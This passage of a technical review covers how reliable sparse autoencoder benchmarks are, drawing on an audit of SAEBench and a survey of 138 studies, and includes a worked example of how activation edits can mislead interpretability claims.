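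In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Two of the six measures he examined failed badly. One, based on SHIFT, tests whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier. The other tests whether removing the latents for one category leaves other categories alone. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE trained, as if training made it worse. The second score also varied a lot when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with a different random seed. At one setting, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have had to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

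The most reliable measure used the 113-dataset approach from Kantamneni's group, and its score changed by only about 0.2% when repeated. But even this measure had trouble distinguishing SAEs of similar design. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starts. The Matryoshka design is meant to reduce absorption by making small groups of latents reconstruct the activation on their own. Only 7 of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the variants, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, the best-scoring variant was different for each random start.

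This makes it hard for SAE designers to tell whether a small change helped. Reconstruction scores are stable enough to show small improvements, but better reconstruction does not necessarily mean better features. Scores that are closer to practical usefulness are often too noisy to show the effect of a small change.

### The October 2026 survey

In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues found that many disagreements came from researchers testing different claims, such as that an SAE recovers known features, that a description of a latent is accurate, that a latent is part of the model's computation, or that it helps with a task. An SAE can pass one of these tests and fail another.

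Results also depended heavily on the details of the comparison. In a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, SAE directions scored 42.3 and difference in means on the ordinary activations scored 84.5. But the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In another study, sentiment circuits improved a classifier's score by 37 points with one prompt wording and by only 3 with another.

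Their warning about editing experiments matters because such experiments had provided some of the best evidence for SAEs. An edit can change a model's output through a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose direction $a$ tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while direction $b$, at right angles to it, affects the output but is normally zero. The activation is $a$ when the concept is present and $-a$ when it is absent. A researcher studies the mixed direction $v = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and changes the activation's component along $v$ from its value in the first case, $1/\sqrt{2}$, to its value in the second, $-1/\sqrt{2}$:

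$$a - \sqrt{2}\,v = a - (a + b) = -b$$

The edit changes the output because it activates $b$. The researcher might conclude that the model uses $v$ to pass on the concept, although $b$ was zero in both original cases. Latents that change the output can therefore be useful for steering without explaining what the model does when it isn't edited.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned linear probe when researchers already know what they want to detect. They suggest controlling a model's output with directions taken directly from its activations before trying to train an SAE. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to discover something new, can reuse one dictionary for many questions, or have already found an SAE to be more efficient or more precise for the task.
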